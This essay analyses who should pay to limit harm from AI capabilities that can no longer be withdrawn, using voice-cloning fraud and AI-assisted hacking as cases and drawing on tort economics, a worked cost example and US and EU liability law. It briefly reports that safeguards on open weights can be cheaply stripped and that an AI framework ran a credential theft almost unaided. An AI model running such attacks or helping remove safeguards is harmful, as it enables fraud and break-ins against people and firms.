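# Who Should Pay to Limit the Harm from an AI Capability That Can No Longer Be Withdrawn

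## What changes when a harmful capability has spread, and who pays now

In the debate over artificial intelligence (AI), diffusion is the spread of a capability to so many holders that no one can withdraw it. A capability is something an AI system can do, such as translating a contract or imitating a voice. Most capabilities do little harm as they spread, but a few are useful to criminals, and some of those have already spread too widely for their makers or any government to withdraw. Limiting the harm is still possible, but it costs money. People disagree about whether that money should come from the companies that develop AI, the intermediaries through which misuse must pass (banks, telephone companies, social networks, hosting services), governments, or the people and firms at risk of being harmed.

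Voice-cloning fraud is the simpler of the two cases that matter most here. Software copies a person's voice from a short recording and speaks any text in that voice, which lets a fraudster pose as a relative or an employer. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that the use of AI for scams and fraud is well documented, but that systematic data on its frequency and severity are still limited. There is therefore no reliable total for the losses.

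The other case is AI-assisted hacking, in which attackers use AI models to find flaws in software, write the code that exploits them and run parts of the break-in. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues cited security analyses by AI companies indicating that criminals and state-linked groups were using the tools. That autumn, Google's threat researchers confirmed that an AI framework had built and run a theft of thousands of logins in under six hours with almost no human help (IBTimes UK, *Google Confirms AI Ran Cyberattack With Almost No Human Intervention*, 2026). Lake (2026), in *‘The assertion that the AI is an autonomous being is insane’*, described an October wave of incidents, some of which exploited a ten-year-old flaw in PHP, a programming language behind many websites. By the end of November, the specialist firms that help companies recover from break-ins were turning victims away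 (Reuters, in Claims Journal, *Overwhelmed Cyber Firms Turn Away Hack Victims as AI-Powered Attacks Surge*, 2026). One of them, the Israeli firm Sygnia, reached capacity when an Asian client reported a breach on 29 October.

### Why withdrawal fails

A company that keeps an AI model on its own servers can switch it off. The maker of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the numbers set in training that determine how the model responds, and anyone can download, run and alter them. If the maker deletes the original, every copy still works. The safeguards may not last either. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) points out that a small team with the weights can remove them cheaply. Weights can also spread without the maker choosing to publish them. Meta at first gave its Llama model only to researchers who asked for it, but the weights were on the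 open internet a week later.

Even if one developer recovered every copy of its model, its rivals would still have theirs, and training a comparable model keeps getting cheaper. Bernardi and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing for GPT-3, the language model OpenAI trained in 2020, cost at least $4.6 million. Two years later, Mosaic was offering the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained 56 models using more computing power than GPT-3 required. A rule that applied at a fixed level of capability would therefore reach ever smaller developers and eventually private citizens, which Bernardi and colleagues think impractical and undesirable.

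Tight control by a single firm achieves less than one might hope. Anthropic limited access to its model Mythos, which is unusually good at finding flaws in software, to about fifty operators of critical infrastructure for the first two months, and later to about 200 organisations. Surnow's *Who Pays?*, an analysis for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, notes that reports of unauthorised use still appeared, that OpenAI and others were building models with similar abilities, and that wider spread may be inevitable.

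The usual measure of how long a developer's restraint lasts is the time gap between the best closed models and the best ones anyone can download. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka 2026) measures this gap as the number of days open-weight models took to match scores that proprietary models had already reached. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind, or about three months, and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the gap with its own index, put the average since January 2026 at four months.

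Other ways of measuring give a longer delay. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compared results on 17 tests and found a gap of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Developers can tune a model to public questions, deliberately or not, so private tests are probably the better guide. All these figures average over many abilities, so the delay for a particular harmful skill could be shorter or longer.

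Still, even ten months is a short time to rebuild a country's defences against fraud or hacking, and the trend is not reassuring. When Moonshot opened K3.1 Pro to paying users in October, only one rival ranked above it on the testing firm Artificial Analysis's index, and Moonshot promised to release the weights within two weeks (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*).

Criminals seldom need the best model. The October hackers profited from a ten-year-old flaw, and a voice-cloning program that runs on an ordinary computer can fool a frightened parent. For such capabilities the gap has already closed, and restricting new models does not affect the copies already in circulation.

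### A fraud, step by step

In a hypothetical but typical case of the voice fraud, a young woman posts a holiday video in which she talks for half a minute. A fraudster saves it, clones her voice with a program on his own computer, and finds her father's name and phone number among personal records for sale online. He then calls the father through an internet phone service that lets him make the daughter's number appear on the father's screen.

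A father answers the phone and hears what sounds like his daughter crying. The caller says she has hit someone with the car and the police are holding her. Someone posing as a lawyer then asks for $8,000 in bail within the hour and asks the father to tell nobody. The father sends the money through his bank's app, from his own phone and with his own password. The receiving account belongs to a student who has rented it out for a small fee. By the time the father reaches his daughter, who is safe at work, the money has passed through two more accounts and into cryptocurrency.

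He could have hung up and called her back, or asked for a code word if the family had agreed on one. These precautions are good and nearly free, but they depend on a man remembering them in a panic, and they protect only the households that have thought of them. A fraudster who reaches a family with a code word loses a few minutes and then calls someone else.

The father lacked most of the facts that would have exposed the fraud. The telephone company could have checked whether the call came from the daughter's line. The student's bank could see an account that normally held a few hundred dollars receive $8,000 and empty within minutes. The father's bank knew that he had never paid this account before. He knew that too, but had no reason to think it odd. No company could observe the program that made the voice, because it was running on the fraudster's own machine.

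Someone whose details are on a company's server can do even less to protect herself from hackers, because she can't fix the server. The company may also be unable to protect itself for a while, because software makers often publish a fix in their source code some time before they ship it. An attacker can use a model to infer the flaw from the fix and exploit it before users have an update to install. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported on its page *Open-weight models* that the downloadable model GLM 5.3 had turned published security fixes for a web browser into working attacks before the update containing them had reached users.

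### What there is to spend money on

Bernardi and colleagues describe a chain of harm that helps sort the measures still available once a capability has spread. Someone develops a capability, it diffuses, someone uses it in a way that could do harm, the use succeeds (the initial harm), and further damage follows (the impact). Measures that act on the first two steps change the capability or who can get it. Measures later in the chain are adaptation, by which they mean reducing the expected damage from a given level of diffusion.

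There are three kinds of adaptation. Avoidance makes the harmful use harder or more expensive to attempt, defense makes an attempt less likely to succeed, and remedy reduces the damage after one has succeeded. One example is spear phishing, in which attackers send deceptive emails tailored to particular employees to get at a company's secrets. The company can avoid some attacks by making its staff's names and contact details hard to find. It can defend itself by training staff and letting very few people open the most sensitive files. It can also prepare a remedy in advance by leaving false documents on its servers, so that a thief cannot tell which of the stolen papers to trust. Punishment comes after the attack but counts as avoidance, because its main use is to discourage the next attempt.

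Applied to the two running cases, the scheme gives a list like this:

| | Voice-cloning fraud | AI-assisted hacking |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid | Telephone companies block calls that display a false number; police pursue people who rent out bank accounts | AI services that run on their makers' servers refuse requests for attack code and close the accounts of those who persist |
| Defend | The payer's bank holds a large payment to a new payee and rings the customer | Software makers ship repairs sooner; companies install them within hours |
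| Remedy | The receiving bank freezes the account and returns what is left | Specialists restore the systems; the company warns customers whose data the thieves took |

Every entry imposes a cost on somebody. Some costs are obvious, such as staff, software and police time. Others are easy to overlook, such as the delay to an honest customer's house purchase while the bank makes its call, or an AI service's refusal of a security researcher's legitimate request. Together these make up the prevention cost, and the party that has to do the work is often not the obvious one to fund it.

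### Three questions that people run together

"Who should pay?" can mean at least three things: who should act, who should fund the action, and who should bear the residual loss, the harm that still occurs after all worthwhile prevention.

Only a bank can hold a large payment and call the customer, so if anyone is to do this, it must be the bank. Who pays for the calls is a separate question. The bank could take the cost out of its profits or recover it in fees from all its customers, a government could subsidise it, or a charge on AI developers could cover it. Some customers will still tell the bank that everything is fine and that the money must go at once. When that money disappears, the loss may fall on the customer, the sending or receiving bank, an insurer or a public fund, regardless of who pays for the calls.

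The confusion is understandable, because lawmakers use the answer to one question to influence the answer to another. A legislature that orders banks to refund victims decides only who bears the loss. It usually also hopes that this will lead banks to spend money on preventing losses, which they may or may not do. It could instead order the banks to make the calls without changing who bears the losses, or it could pay for the calls out of taxes.

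Compensation moves a loss from the victim to whoever finances the refund. Bernardi and colleagues list compensation schemes among the remedies for attacks on infrastructure, and a full refund does undo the damage for the victim, but the thief still has the money. Spending on freezing stolen funds faster can reduce the total loss, while refunds reduce it only if those who now bear the loss respond by preventing more.

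### Where the costs fall today

For now, the victim bears most of the cost. In the United States, the federal rules that make banks refund unauthorised transfers generally do not cover a payment the customer made himself, even if he was deceived. The father in the example would therefore probably lose his $8,000. Britain is an exception, having required banks since October 2024 to reimburse most victims of this kind.

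A company that suffers a break-in may pay a ransom, and it also pays for lost business, repairs and lawsuits. Surnow lists ransoms of $4.4 million from Colonial Pipeline in 2021, $15 million from the casino operator Caesars in 2023 and $19 million from the law firm Weil, Gotshal & Manges in 2026. Companies face lawsuits because American law tends to hold them responsible to the customers whose data they lost. After losing such data, the credit-reporting firm Equifax spent $221.5 million in the short term, $575 million to $700 million on settlements and at least $1 billion on court-ordered security improvements. Surnow expects the burden to fall most heavily on small and foreign firms.

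Suppliers further up the chain have mostly escaped consequences. Surnow notes that SolarWinds was not held accountable for a large attack that its software carried to customers in 2020, and that Anthropic faced no repercussions after attackers used its model Claude for espionage in 2025. Whether the maker of a model is liable for what others do with it remains unsettled. InternetUA's *Компанії сперечаються, хто має платити за збитки від AI-атак* (2026), a Ukrainian news summary, describes the obstacles for an American victim. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes unauthorised access a crime but gives no right to sue over the negligent design of software. A victim who sues for ordinary negligence must prove that the developer owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused the loss. The European Union is extending its rules on defective products to AI, so claimants will not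 have to prove negligence, but the new rules mainly protect individuals and do not cover businesses' losses.

Insurance spreads some of the loss among potential victims, but how much is uncertain. Jones (2026), in *Insurance sector begins to offer clarity on AI-related cyber claims*, found that many policyholders were unsure of their position as more capable AI systems arrived. The attacker pays very little. InternetUA mentions one who used commercially available models to break into more than a hundred corporate websites, at an estimated few tens of dollars per successful break-in.

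That series of break-ins was fresh in people's minds when the matter came up at Reuters NEXT, the news agency's conference in New York at the start of December 2026. According to CFi.CN's *AI网络攻击激增 企业高管质疑科技巨头责任归属* (2026), a Chinese summary of the discussion, the chief executive of the food company Kraft Heinz said that technology firms could not simply regulate themselves and that the people who create the models should carry more of the responsibility. When asked, in effect, who should pay, he was unsure. The chief executive of the parcel carrier UPS said first that her company holds 70 petabytes of data and must answer for it if something goes wrong. She also wanted AI laboratories to share responsibility for the cost of security, in ways that would depend on the case, and said that seven days, once an acceptable time to repair a flaw, was now far too long.

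Google's head of infrastructure stressed that AI can help defenders find and repair flaws faster and prove mathematically that software is safe. InternetUA also reports that Google's representative, discussing liability, compared AI developers to computer makers, whom nobody expects to pay for crimes committed on their machines.

The three were partly answering different questions. The head of UPS spoke mainly about who should act, and accepted that others might help with the cost. The Google comparison is about who should bear the loss, and is compatible with Google spending a great deal on prevention. The head of Kraft Heinz assigned responsibility without saying whether he meant acting, paying for prevention or bearing the loss. The comparison with computers is stronger for some developers than for others. A company that runs its model on its own servers can see what customers ask for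 and refuse requests, which a computer maker cannot do. A company that has released the weights is in much the same position as the computer maker, though by its own choice.

There are four main answers to the question of who should pay. The first is developers, because they created the capability and earn money from it. The second is platforms, banks and other intermediaries, because misuse has to pass through their systems and they can stop it there. The third is the public, through taxes or a common fund, because everyone benefits from the protection and no single firm will supply enough of it. The fourth is potential victims, because they know what they have to lose and will take less care if someone else pays.

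## The economic test: which division of costs prevents the most harm for the least money

Supporters of all four answers tend to argue from one economic standard. They add what everyone spends on preventing a harm to the loss that still occurs, and prefer the arrangement with the smallest total. The standard comes mostly from writing on tort law, which determines when people must compensate those they have harmed, and above all from Yale law professor Guido Calabresi's *The Costs of Accidents* (1970). Coleman (2005), in *The Costs of The Costs of Accidents*, criticizes the book's influence but still ranks it as the most important book on tort theory in fifty years.

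Under the economic test, some harm is worth tolerating because preventing it would cost more. If a bank would have to spend $10 million on extra checks to stop $4 million of fraud, the country is better off accepting the fraud. At least at first, the test also leaves out who ends up poorer.

### Costs that the price leaves out

The case for charging producers for the harm they do to outsiders goes back about a century. In *The Economics of Welfare*, the Cambridge economist Arthur Pigou examined transactions in which one person, while providing a paid service to another, also harms third parties who cannot get compensation. Economists now call this kind of cost an externality. For example, a factory owner pays for his coal and labour, but his neighbours pay for the extra laundry, cleaning and lighting that his smoke makes necessary. He therefore burns more coal than he would if he had to cover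 their costs too.

Pigou's remarks on alcohol in the same chapter are closer to the problem of AI misuse. Borrowing a point from the playwright Bernard Shaw, he wrote that the cost of the extra policemen and prisons the drink trade makes necessary should be counted against it. The brewer hurts nobody directly, but some of his customers do, and taxpayers pay the bill. A company that sells voice cloning is in a similar position.

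His remedy was to tax activities that harm others without compensating them, and to pay a subsidy, which he called a bounty, for activities that benefit others without being paid for it. Suppose each subscription to a cloning service adds, on average, $3 a month to other people's fraud losses. A $3 monthly tax adds that cost to the price, and customers who value the service at less than its full cost give it up. A subsidy could suit banks, because a bank that closes an account its owner has rented to thieves protects the customers of every other bank and collects nothing from them. Without a subsidy, it will probably close fewer such accounts than would be worthwhile overall.

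A tax of this kind works by changing what a company does next. A company that still controls its service can respond by raising the price, screening its customers or dropping a risky feature. Once a program is on thousands of private computers, its maker can no longer raise the price or turn customers away. Taxing the maker then raises money and may make it more careful with its next product, but it doesn't stop thieves from using the old one.

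### Harm has two sides

Coase (1960) argued in *The Problem of Social Cost* that restraining A from harming B also harms A, so the task is to avoid the more serious of the two harms. Economists since Pigou had instead asked how to restrain A. Coase's example was a confectioner whose machinery disturbed the doctor next door. Silencing the machines would allow more medical care but mean fewer sweets, and nobody can tell whether that is a good trade without knowing what each is worth.

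The test should ignore the thief's lost profit but count the burden that measures against fraud often place on people acting lawfully. People who have lost their speech use cloned voices, and most large payments to new payees are honest.

Coase then asked whether it matters whom the law holds liable, using the example of a rancher whose cattle stray onto a neighbour's crops. The first steer destroys one ton of crops a year, the second two more, the third three more and the fourth four more. A ton sells for $1. If the rancher is liable, keeping a third steer costs him $3 in damages. If he is not, the farmer will offer him up to $3 to give it up, so keeping it means turning down $3. Either way, he keeps the third steer only if the extra meat is worth more than $3. Liability therefore affects how much money each man ends up with, but not the size of the herd.

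This holds only if bargaining is free, which Coase called a very unrealistic assumption. The parties have to find each other, negotiate, write a contract and check that everyone keeps to it. The father in the voice fraud cannot do that with every telephone company, platform and software maker that a thief might one day use. A bank and a social network could do it with each other, since both have lawyers and a reason to deal with each other again. Where bargaining costs too much, the law's first allocation tends to remain in place, and it then affects how much harm occurs as well as who bears it.

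Coase thought that when bargains fail, doing nothing would often cost less than government intervention, because officials make mistakes too and running a scheme costs money. But he thought regulation was more likely to be worth its cost when a harm, like smoke, affects many people, as voice-cloning fraud does.

### The cheapest cost avoider

If people cannot strike the bargain themselves, judges and legislators can try to guess what they would have agreed. Calabresi and Melamed (1972), in *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability*, proposed putting the cost of accidents or pollution on the party that can avoid it most cheaply, the cheapest cost avoider. If no one is sure who that is, they would put the cost on whoever can most easily pay the right party to act. A bank can do this far more easily than its customers can, because it can approach a social network about fraudulent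 accounts, which a single defrauded father cannot do.

The least-cost avoider principle is attractive because it avoids a long argument about who caused what. But it assumes that either party could prevent the accident alone, a weakness Shavell (2005) notes in a footnote in *Liability for Accidents*. The assumption holds for two cars in the same lane, where only one needs to change speed, but not for voice fraud, where a platform's filter stops some attempts, the bank's checks stop some of the rest, and a few get past both.

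Even where one party's care would be enough, the parties may not know whose care would cost less. Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa (2007), in *Least-Cost Avoidance*, give the example of two bystanders on opposite sides of a river in which someone is drowning. Neither knows how hard the rescue would be for the other, so neither can predict whom a court would blame. A bystander who dives in spares both of them the risk of liability but bears all the effort himself. Both sides therefore take too little care, which Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa call a tragedy of common safety. They recommend fining anyone who fails to take a required precaution, whether or not harm follows, because one party's care cannot spare another the fine. They acknowledge that they assume an ideal regulator, free of the influence that industries often gain over the agencies that supervise them.

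### When both sides can take care

To handle partial measures, economists use a model that starts with Brown (1973), in *Toward an Economic Theory of Liability*, and that Shavell, a Harvard economist, extended. There is an injurer, who spends x on care, and a victim, who spends y. L(x, y) is the loss to expect when they spend those amounts, that is, the probability of an accident multiplied by the harm it would do. It shrinks as either of them spends more. The aim is to minimise

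x + y + L(x, y)

Shavell writes the best amounts of care as x\* and y\*. At those amounts, the last dollar either party spends saves one dollar of expected loss.

Shavell (2002), in *Economic Analysis of Accident Law*, illustrates this with an accident that does 100 of harm and that only the injurer can prevent. Without care, it has a 15% chance of happening, so the expected loss is 15. Moderate care costs 3 and cuts the chance to 10%, for a total cost of 13. High care costs 6 and cuts it to 8%, for a total cost of 14. Moderate care is therefore best, even though high care would mean fewer accidents.

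In the voice fraud, the person who actually does the injury is the thief, and he rarely pays. So the injurer in the model has to stand for a lawful party whose precautions change the risk, such as a developer, a platform or a bank. Each liability rule gives the two sides different reasons to take care:

| Rule | The injurer's care | The victim's care | Who bears the residual loss |
|---|---|---|---|
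| No liability | None | The best response to a careless injurer | Victim |
| Strict liability (the injurer always pays) | The best response to a careless victim | None | Injurer |
| Strict liability, but careless victims get nothing | x\* | y\* | Injurer |
| Negligence (the injurer pays only if careless) | x\* | y\* | Victim |

Injurers spend nothing on care under no liability because they never pay for the loss, and victims spend nothing under plain strict liability because they are always compensated. Under negligence, suppose the court requires injurers to spend x\* on care. An injurer who spends that much owes nothing more, so his total cost is x\*. If he spends less, he must also pay for accidents, and his total cost is then at least x\* plus the cost of the accidents that would still happen at x\*, because x\* minimizes the sum of care and accident costs. He therefore spends x\*. Victims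 know that they will bear the remaining losses, so they choose y\* in their own interest.

That seems to make negligence and the modified form of strict liability equally good, but they differ in how much of the risky activity people do. Under negligence, a bank that carries out every required check on instant transfers pays for the checks but not for the frauds that get through, so it will offer instant transfers in some cases where a slower payment would be better for everyone. Under the modified strict liability, a customer who follows the rules doesn't bear the fraud losses, so the customer is the one who takes more risks. Shavell showed in 1980 that no liability rule based only on care leads both sides to the right level of activity.

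### A worked example

A calculation shows what these rules do when several parties can help. Suppose that a country would lose $100 million a year to one kind of voice fraud if nobody acted, and that the voice-cloning software is already public. Five measures are available. The figures are invented and are in millions of dollars a year.

| Measure | Cost | Share of the loss it removes | Total if it is the only measure |
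|---|---|---|---|
| Developer adds safeguards | 5 | 5% | 100 |
| Police pursue the thieves | 8 | 20% | 88 |
| Platform filters accounts and messages | 12 | 40% | 72 |
| Bank checks payments | 16 | 50% | 66 |
| Customers stay vigilant | 30 | 10% | 120 |

Each measure removes a fixed share of the loss that remains after the others. The platform's filter reduces the loss from 100 to 60, and the bank's checks halve that to 30. The two measures cost 28, so the total is 58, and no other combination has a lower total. Using all five measures would reduce the loss to about 21, but they would cost 71, for a total of about 92.

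Police work costs 8 and would save 20 if it were the only measure. With the filter and the checks in place, it saves only 6, which is less than it costs. A measure can therefore be worth its cost on its own and still not belong in the best set. If the unchecked loss were more than about 133, police work would save more than it costs even with the other two measures in place.

Someone looking for a single cheapest cost avoider would choose the bank, which has the lowest figure in the last column, 66. This is reasonable, but it costs 8 million a year more than having both the bank and the platform act.

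### Three ways to send the bill

The best set of measures does little good unless the platform and the bank have a reason to adopt it. If a law makes the bank refund every victim, the bank loses 100 if it does nothing, but its total cost is 66 if it installs checks, so it installs them. The platform could then prevent another 20 in losses by spending 12, but the saving would go to the bank, so the platform does nothing and the total stays at 66.

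The bank could pay the platform any price between 12 and 20 to filter, and both would gain. This is the kind of bargain Coase had in mind, and it would reduce the total to 58. With one bank and one platform, it would probably happen. But with a hundred banks, each would benefit from the filter and prefer that another bank pay for it. Calabresi and Melamed count the cost of excluding such freeloaders among the costs of negotiation.

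Splitting the losses equally between bank and platform looks fairer, but it weakens the incentive to prevent them, because each party pays the full cost of its own measure and gets only half of the benefit. Britain already splits refunds equally, though between the sending and receiving banks. If the bank is already checking payments, the platform's filter would cut the loss from 50 to 30. The platform's half of that saving is 10 and the filter costs 12, so it leaves the filter off. If the platform is already filtering, the bank's checks would cut the loss from 60 to 30. The bank's half of that saving is 15 and the checks cost 16, so it doesn't check. Only one of them acts, and the total cost of losses and prevention is 66 if it is the bank and 72 if it is the platform. Each would rather the other acted, so both have a reason to delay.

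An unequal split does not help, because the shares the bank and the platform would need to bear add up to 113% of the loss. The bank needs to bear at least 53% before its checks pay for themselves when the filter is already in place, and the platform needs to bear at least 60% before the filter pays for itself when the checks are already in place.

Holmstrom described the general problem in *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982). When several people produce a joint result and divide all of it among themselves, each has a reason to leave the effort to the others. He concluded that someone outside the team has to run an incentive scheme in which the payments do not add up to the value of the result. Here, a government could charge the bank and the platform each the full remaining loss. Both would act, because each would keep the whole saving from its own measure. But together they would pay 60 for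 a loss of 30, and they would no doubt object.

Shavell mentions a related idea that gives both sides the right incentives, in which injurers pay the state for the harm and victims bear their own losses. Carbonara, Guerra and Parisi (2016), in *Sharing Residual Liability*, think it is unlikely to be used in practice, because a blameless victim would get nothing while the injurer paid in full, and a victim with nothing to gain has no reason to sue.

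Another approach gives each firm its own task. The platform must filter, the bank must check, and a firm that fails to do its task pays the whole loss. Singapore has adopted something close to this for phishing. The platform can spend 12 or face a bill of 50, and the bank can spend 16 or face a bill of 60, so both comply. The total is 58, and the firms don't need to bargain. Fines only a little above 12 and 16 would have the same effect, as the argument of Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa implies.

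| Rule | Platform pays | Bank pays | Victims bear | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank liable, no deal with the platform | 0 | 66 | 0 | 66 |
| Bank liable, pays the platform 12 to filter | 0 | 58 | 0 | 58 |
| Equal split, bank acts | 25 | 41 | 0 | 66 |
| Equal split, platform acts | 42 | 30 | 0 | 72 |
| Each does its own task or pays the whole loss | 12 | 16 | 30 | 58 |

One drawback of assigning tasks is that whoever writes the rule has to know which tasks to order. Shavell makes the same point about courts, which cannot set a standard of care without knowing how care changes the risk. Suppose the bank's checks really cost 35, counting the delays to honest customers' payments. The rule would still require them, and the total would be 77, compared with 68 if only the filter and the police were used.

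Firms that have done what the law requires also have no reason to look for better ways to prevent harm. Imagine that the bank could replace its checks with new ones that cost 20 and stop 65% of the fraud instead of half. With the filter running, the change would cost the bank 4 more and save victims 9. The bank has already met its legal duty, so it does not switch, and the total stays at 58. A bank that had to refund every victim would switch even without a deal with the platform, because its costs would fall from 66 to 55. Full liability for the bank therefore does better when somebody has to discover the options, though it looked worse when everyone knew them all.

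### The loss that nobody could have prevented cheaply

Even when each firm does its task and nobody is careless, victims are left with a loss of 30. The law has usually put all of this kind of residual loss on one party, the victim under negligence and the injurer under strict liability. Carbonara and colleagues asked when it would be better to split it between them.

Economists long resisted sharing because they expected it to weaken care, as it does in the equal split above, where the bank and the platform owed half of the loss whatever they did. Carbonara and colleagues find that sharing leaves the reason for care intact if it begins only after everyone has taken the required care. If the platform, the bank and the victims each took a third of the residual loss of 30, the platform would pay 22 in all, while skipping the filter would still cost it 50. The total remains 58, and a legislature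 can choose who bears the residual loss without undoing the prevention.

The choice still affects how much people engage in the activity. Carbonara and colleagues would put more of the loss on the party whose activity is riskier, and less on the party whose activity is worth more. They take the case of a truck and a car that collide in bad weather with neither driver at fault. The truck's work is more valuable but also more dangerous. If the truck driver owes nothing, he drives too much, and if he owes everything, the car's owner drives too much. Sharing the loss is a compromise between the two. They doubt that judges could measure risk and value well, and they see that as a reason to share the loss, since sharing limits the damage from guessing wrong.

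### What release changes

These totals assume that the software is already public. Before release, the developer's safeguards would have been far more effective, because every user had to go through the developer's servers. If the safeguards had cost the same 5 but removed 90% of the loss, the total would have been 15. No one else's precautions would then have been worth their cost. Bank checks, for example, would have cost 16 and saved only 5 more.

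Release therefore adds 43 million a year, the difference between 58 and 15. It also changes who should act, so the party to charge before release need not be the party that should act afterwards. Before release, the developer is the cheapest cost avoider by a wide margin. Afterwards, once the filter and the checks are running, the developer would spend 5 million to save 1.5 million, and requiring it to do so would be wasteful.

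Whether the developer should pay for what others now have to do is a separate question. Expecting a bill for the 43 million could have changed its decision to release the software, though sending the bill now cannot undo the release. If the developer stood to gain 20 million a year and faced no liability, it would release the software, because the extra 43 million would fall on other people. This is Pigou's externality again, but it comes from the release itself rather than from each use. The release might still be right if hospitals, small firms and researchers gained another 50 million a year from having the software for free, because the total gain of 70 million would exceed the 43 million. Someone would still have to pay the 43 million every year.

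### What the arithmetic omits

The example assumes that the bank's checks catch half of whatever the filter misses. If the filter and the checks mostly catch the same clumsy frauds, the filter adds little and the bank might as well act alone. If they catch entirely different frauds, the remaining loss is only 10 and the total drops to 38. No one can tell which case is closer to the truth without data from both firms, which firms rarely pool.

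The calculation also assumes that thieves give up when a measure stops them. If half of the blocked fraud reappeared elsewhere, through another bank or an unfiltered channel, the filter and the checks together would reduce the total only to 93 million. The bank's checks alone would do slightly better, at 91 million, and the saving would shrink from 42 million a year to 9 million.

Administering the rules also costs money, and Calabresi counted that cost alongside prevention and loss. In the example, assigning tasks saves 8 million compared with making the bank fully liable. That advantage would disappear if regulators and lawyers spent more than 8 million deciding who had done their task.

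The same total loss can also feel very different depending on how it is divided. A residual loss of $30 million could mean 3,750 families losing $8,000 each, or ten million bank customers paying $3 a year. Most people would prefer the certain $3 to a small chance of losing $8,000, even when the average cost is the same. Calabresi counted this as the benefit of spreading costs, but a simple sum of dollars leaves it out.

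Shavell sets aside the distribution of wealth, arguing that governments can correct it through taxes, and mostly leaves out fairness to keep the analysis manageable. Coleman objects to treating accidents as a matter of costs, because it then no longer matters whether anyone did wrong or violated a right. Under the economic test, a developer who released the software recklessly should pay only if making it pay would lower the total cost.

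## The case for charging developers

People who would charge developers mostly accept the economic test and argue that it supports charging them, at least until a capability has spread. A developer decides what its system can do, whether to release it and whether to publish the weights. It collects the revenue and knows better than any regulator how easily users get around the safeguards. In the worked example, $5 million of safeguards before release would have removed 90% of the fraud, while all five measures after release together cost $71 million and remove about 79%.

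A developer that expects to pay for the losses has a reason to spend the $5 million while it still can. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made this point to a congressional committee in September 2026. According to *Bring On the AI Lawsuits* (Uren, 2026), he said the best way to guarantee safety was for those creating the technology to be "liable for what they build and generate", and he complained that the leading AI laboratories were asking for protection from liability instead.

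Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, supports part of the case for charging developers, although he opposes using liability to police customers' misuse. He lists work that only a developer can lead, such as hardening a model against users who try to trick it and watching for illicit requests. He imagines AI agents committing 10,000 frauds in a day. If the police pursue each case and nothing happens to the developer, it has almost no duty to prevent the next day's frauds, and he calls leaving that burden to taxpayers fundamentally unjust.

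Experts on AI also assign developers much of the responsibility. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 using the Delphi method, in which participants give anonymous ratings, read one another's reasons and may then revise their ratings. Over three rounds, the experts rated how responsible seven groups were for addressing each of 24 risks, on a scale from 1 to 5. Developers of general-purpose AI received a median of 4 or 5 for nearly every risk, as did governments, regulators and standards bodies. Members of the public received 2 or 3, although the experts thought them among the most exposed.

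These ratings are weaker support for charging developers than they appear. Saeri and colleagues defined responsibility as a mixture of obligation, ability and causal influence, so the ratings concern who should act rather than who should pay. Governments scored as high as developers, even though they did not build the systems. The ratings are also general, so they do not reflect how ability changes once the weights are public. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia funded the work and reviewed its design, though it did not influence the data. Banks are also candidates to pay, but the researchers defined their groups by role in AI, so the ratings do not show how developers compare with banks.

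### What a victim has to prove today

If the father in the voice fraud learned which program had copied his daughter's voice and sued its maker in an American court, he would probably have to prove negligence. Each element would be hard to prove.

A victim who sues the developer must first establish that it owed him a duty of care. This is difficult because the two have never dealt with each other, and American courts are reluctant to make one party protect strangers from a third party's crimes. He must then prove that the developer failed to take reasonable care. Gabriel Weil, a law professor who wants much heavier liability for AI companies, explains in his Noema magazine essay *Your AI Breaks It?* how narrow that inquiry is. If he runs someone over in his SUV, the court asks whether he was speeding, texting or drunk, but not whether he needed such a large car or whether the trip was worth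 the risk to others. Similarly, a court would look at whether a developer ran the usual tests, and probably not at whether it should have released the system at all. Weil thinks that a developer that had done the standard checks would be unlikely to pay for a huge internet scam, even if its engineers knew that the safeguards would probably fail.

Causation is even harder to prove. The father has to show that the fraud would not have happened without the maker's carelessness. If the thief could have downloaded any of five similar programs, the maker can reply that its own care would have changed nothing. That defense gets stronger as a capability spreads. Courts also often hold that a deliberate crime breaks the chain of causation between someone's earlier carelessness and the harm, but they make an exception where the danger of that crime is what made the earlier conduct careless. For example,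 a storage company that leaves its gate open all night cannot excuse itself by blaming the burglar. A company that sold voice cloning with no checks, knowing that fraudsters were among its customers, might fall within the exception, but courts have yet to settle how far it applies to AI.

Product liability, the law on defective goods, offers little more. In most of the United States it covers physical injury to people and property but not purely economic loss, as the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, points out. The father's $8,000 loss is purely economic, as is most of what a company loses in a break-in.

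Under strict liability, the father would not have to prove a breach, but courts may not extend it to AI. In *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, the law professor Ryan Calo told Axios that judges are unlikely to apply it under current law if they see AI as socially useful. He still expects negligence law to push companies towards better testing, as it has in computer security. A negligence claim can sometimes succeed even when a model's workings are secret. Anat Lior, another law professor, gave Axios the example of a self-driving car that runs a red light, where a court can infer fault without examining the software.

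The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive will make it easier for some victims to win compensation. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, and it counts software, including AI, as a product. Claimants must prove a defect, damage and a link between them, but not carelessness. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a court may presume the defect or the link. If a defect contributed to the harm, the manufacturer owes the same amount even if a criminal also contributed.

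The directive does much less for victims of the two harms at issue here. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, damaged property, or lost or corrupted data. Property and data used only for professional purposes are excluded. If a hacker destroys a woman's family photographs, she might recover the cost of restoring them. A company that pays a ransom cannot claim. Neither can the father, because the directive does not cover purely financial loss. A program that copies voices exactly as advertised may not count as defective. Free, open-source software supplied outside commercial activity is exempt, and software already on the market stays under the old rules, so the directive mostly does not cover copies that have already spread.

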